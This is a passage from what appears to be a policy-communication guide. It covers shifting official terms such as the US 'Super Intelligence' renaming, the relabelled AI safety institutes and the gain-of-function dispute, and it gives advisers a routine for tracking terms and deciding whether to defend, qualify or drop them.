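### Who adopted the new term

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, answered the order within a day. Under his own executive order, state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. The press release, Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes this as "declaring the obvious" and includes a joke that super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House. The joke helped Newsom politically, but his order was also practical because California's AI laws all use the old term.

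In early December Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". One member can't speak for Congress, and "close to" is open to dispute, but his rule would at least keep the technical meaning of "SI" in legislation.

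By then, Giella found, executive branch officials mostly used the new term, but "AI" still appeared on some of the same pages. A State Department web page called a supply chain initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Agencies can change their own wording much faster than they can change the names of other people's projects.

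Word choice has also become a sign of loyalty. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". A California state employee who writes "Super Intelligence" is ignoring the governor. The term "global warming" divided Americans in a similar way. An outside adviser who briefs both sides should probably keep "AI", which the statutes still use, and mention the federal name once.

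### The renamed safety institutes

"AI safety" lost favour more gradually. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both had renamed theirs by mid-2025.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (14 February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (3 June 2025) |
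| Reason given | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications | To support innovation and protect national security without excessive regulation |
| What it dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus | "Safety" as the stated purpose |
| What it kept | Tests of leading models and research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
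| What it added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | More attention to foreign models, and a duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation |

In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". This was mostly true of its research on extreme risks, as it went on to fund work on alignment and to test whether models cheat. But its founding plans had also included effects on society, and it dropped bias from its scope, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected to. The renaming therefore hurt campaigners against biased hiring software more than researchers on loss of control.

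The American change was sharper in tone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Three months earlier, *Wired* had reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". Yet the renamed centre still tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, which many specialists would call safety work.

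"AI safety" became a political label partly because it covered so many issues. President Biden's main executive order on AI, issued in 2023, dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, but also with civil rights and discrimination. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The broad label had helped people with different worries work together, but it also made it possible for opponents of one issue to attack all the others with it.

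At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and that he had come to discuss opportunity. Britain renamed its institute three days later. The government didn't give American politics as a reason, and a name change takes longer than three days to prepare, but many observers connected the two. The summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit, while Paris hosted the AI Action Summit and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

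An official who rejects the term "AI safety" may therefore still support much of the work. An adviser in Washington could ask for "tests of whether AI models can help people build biological weapons" without using either label. An adviser who wants action on discrimination can't avoid the disagreement by changing the wording, because it is about the work itself.

### "Gain-of-function" in Congress

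A dispute about virus research shows what can happen when an official definition is much narrower than the common reading. In biology, "gain-of-function" research broadly means giving an organism a new or stronger ability. This includes routine work, such as adapting a flu strain to grow well enough to make vaccine. The US government's special review rules of 2017 covered only experiments expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease.

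At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of funding gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. In July, Paul cited a 2017 paper in which scientists from Wuhan described making hybrid bat coronaviruses, and he suggested that Fauci had lied to Congress. Fauci replied that qualified staff had judged that the work was not gain-of-function research. He was using the narrow regulatory definition of the term, while Paul was using a broader one.

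Nearly three years later, in May 2024, a House subcommittee asked the NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, whether the agency had funded such research in Wuhan. Tabak said it depended on the definition: "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did." He added that this generic research needed no special regulation because it posed no threat. His answer was consistent with Fauci's, but to anyone who had followed the story through headlines, it looked as if the agency had denied the funding for three years and then admitted it.

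The dispute was about oversight as well as wording. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the hybrid viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that the grant recipient had not reported this promptly. Legislators had good reason to ask whether the agency had supervised the work properly, and a better definition would not have settled that question. But the argument over the label took up time they could have spent asking about the experiments.

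Fauci could have described the work before classifying it: "We funded experiments that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. Our reviewers decided the experiments didn't meet the government's definition of research needing special review." He could then have given the reviewers' reasons. Paul could still have disagreed, but the later testimony wouldn't have looked like a reversal.

The "Super Intelligence" order creates the same problem. Suppose a senator asks an Energy Department official in 2027, "Is your department building superintelligence?" The official thinks of the technical sense and says no. The senator then quotes the department's announcement about advancing "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". The official would do better to begin by describing what the projects do.

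### Keeping track of a term

An organisation that briefs governments regularly can catch these changes with a short routine:

1. Every few months, collect recent documents from each audience and note what each important term means in them.
2. Keep a table of old and new terms, with the date of each change and the people it binds.
3. Tie each use in a briefing to a definition, and name the law or body it comes from if the definition is official.
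4. Decide whether to defend the term, qualify it or drop it.

For the first step, 20 documents per audience are enough to detect a large shift. Suppose 18 of 20 papers from congressional offices used "superintelligence" in the technical sense in September and only 11 of 20 did in December. If usage hadn't changed, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. A fall from 18 to 16 could easily be chance. Speeches and questions in hearings belong in the collection too, because officials who write "SI" to comply with an order may still say "AI".

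Dickey describes the problem for companies as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all of them. The table in the second step is for this purpose. In December 2026 it might begin like this:

| Term | Who uses it, and since when | What it covers | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence (SI) | US executive branch, since 29 September 2026 | Everything in the statutory definition of AI | "AI (in federal documents, 'Super Intelligence')" |
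| Superintelligence | Researchers, and legislators in London and Washington | AI far beyond human ability; in Sanders and Casar's bill, also AI that matches people | The ability in question, with the label after it |
| Artificial intelligence | US statutes, California and most of the world | Depends on the law | "AI", with the law's name if a duty depends on it |
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | Documents from before 14 February 2025 | The present AI Security Institute | The new name, with the old one in brackets at first mention |
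| US AI Safety Institute | Documents from before 3 June 2025 | The present Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same |

The dates matter because old documents stay in circulation. In a federal report from August 2026, "superintelligence" probably has its technical sense, but in one from November it may mean any AI. Quotations should keep the original word, with an explanation beside it if necessary. Automatically replacing every "AI" in a file is risky because it would also change the titles of laws and the text of contracts.

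The third step is most important where official sources use different terms. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and company policies. A supplier that answers a federal questionnaire about its "SI systems" should say it is using the order's definition, and keep a copy of that definition in case Congress adopts a different one.

### Whether to defend, qualify or drop a term

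The choice depends mainly on how many listeners still understand the intended meaning, and on whether a good substitute exists.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Laws or standards depend on the old meaning, and most of the audience still uses it | "Artificial intelligence" in statutes |
| Qualify | Different parts of the audience use different meanings, and a short definition settles which one applies | "Superintelligence" in Congress |
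| Drop | Listeners misread the term even with a definition, or react to the label before hearing the proposal | "AI safety" as a heading in a paper for the Trump administration |

Defending a term means using it consistently and correcting mistakes that matter, as Lieu proposes to do. This works best for people with some authority over usage, such as legislators, standards bodies and editors. An adviser who spends five minutes of a meeting correcting a minister's vocabulary will probably persuade the minister about the word but lose their attention. Federal agency officials have to follow the order, but they can still put the definition beside "Super Intelligence" and describe more capable systems in plain words.

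Keeping a term and adding a definition is easier than replacing it, but doesn't always prevent misreading. If three of ten interviewees misread "superintelligence" on its own and none do when a definition follows it, the definition is enough. If three still misread it, more explanation probably won't help, and the adviser should describe the idea without using the term. The definition also needs to accompany the term wherever it could be read out of context, such as in a title, on a slide or in a sentence that a journalist might quote.

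Dropping a term can cause problems that are easy to miss. Officials may think that a new name refers to a new problem, or that the old problem has gone away. Opponents can present the change as a retreat, and colleagues who keep the old term may suspect the adviser of abandoning the cause. People who search for the new name won't find the older research. Anyone tracing the British institute's work, for example, has to search for four names, because it began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute within the year, and took its present name in 2025.

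The replacement can also acquire the original's bad associations. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill. If officials dislike "AI safety" because they oppose regulation, they will come to dislike "AI security" once it appears in enough proposals to regulate. A new label helps when the old one caused the misunderstanding, but it won't help for long when people object to the policy.

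Some official changes don't last. A later president can revoke an executive order in a day, and the order on Super Intelligence doesn't change the statutes. It makes sense to add the new term to briefings at once, because readers are already seeing it, but to wait before removing the old one. An adviser could set conditions for removing it in advance, such as Congress defining "Super Intelligence" in law, or most of the audience's documents using the new meaning at two reviews in a row. Until then, using "AI" with one explanatory clause adds six or seven words and is easy to undo.
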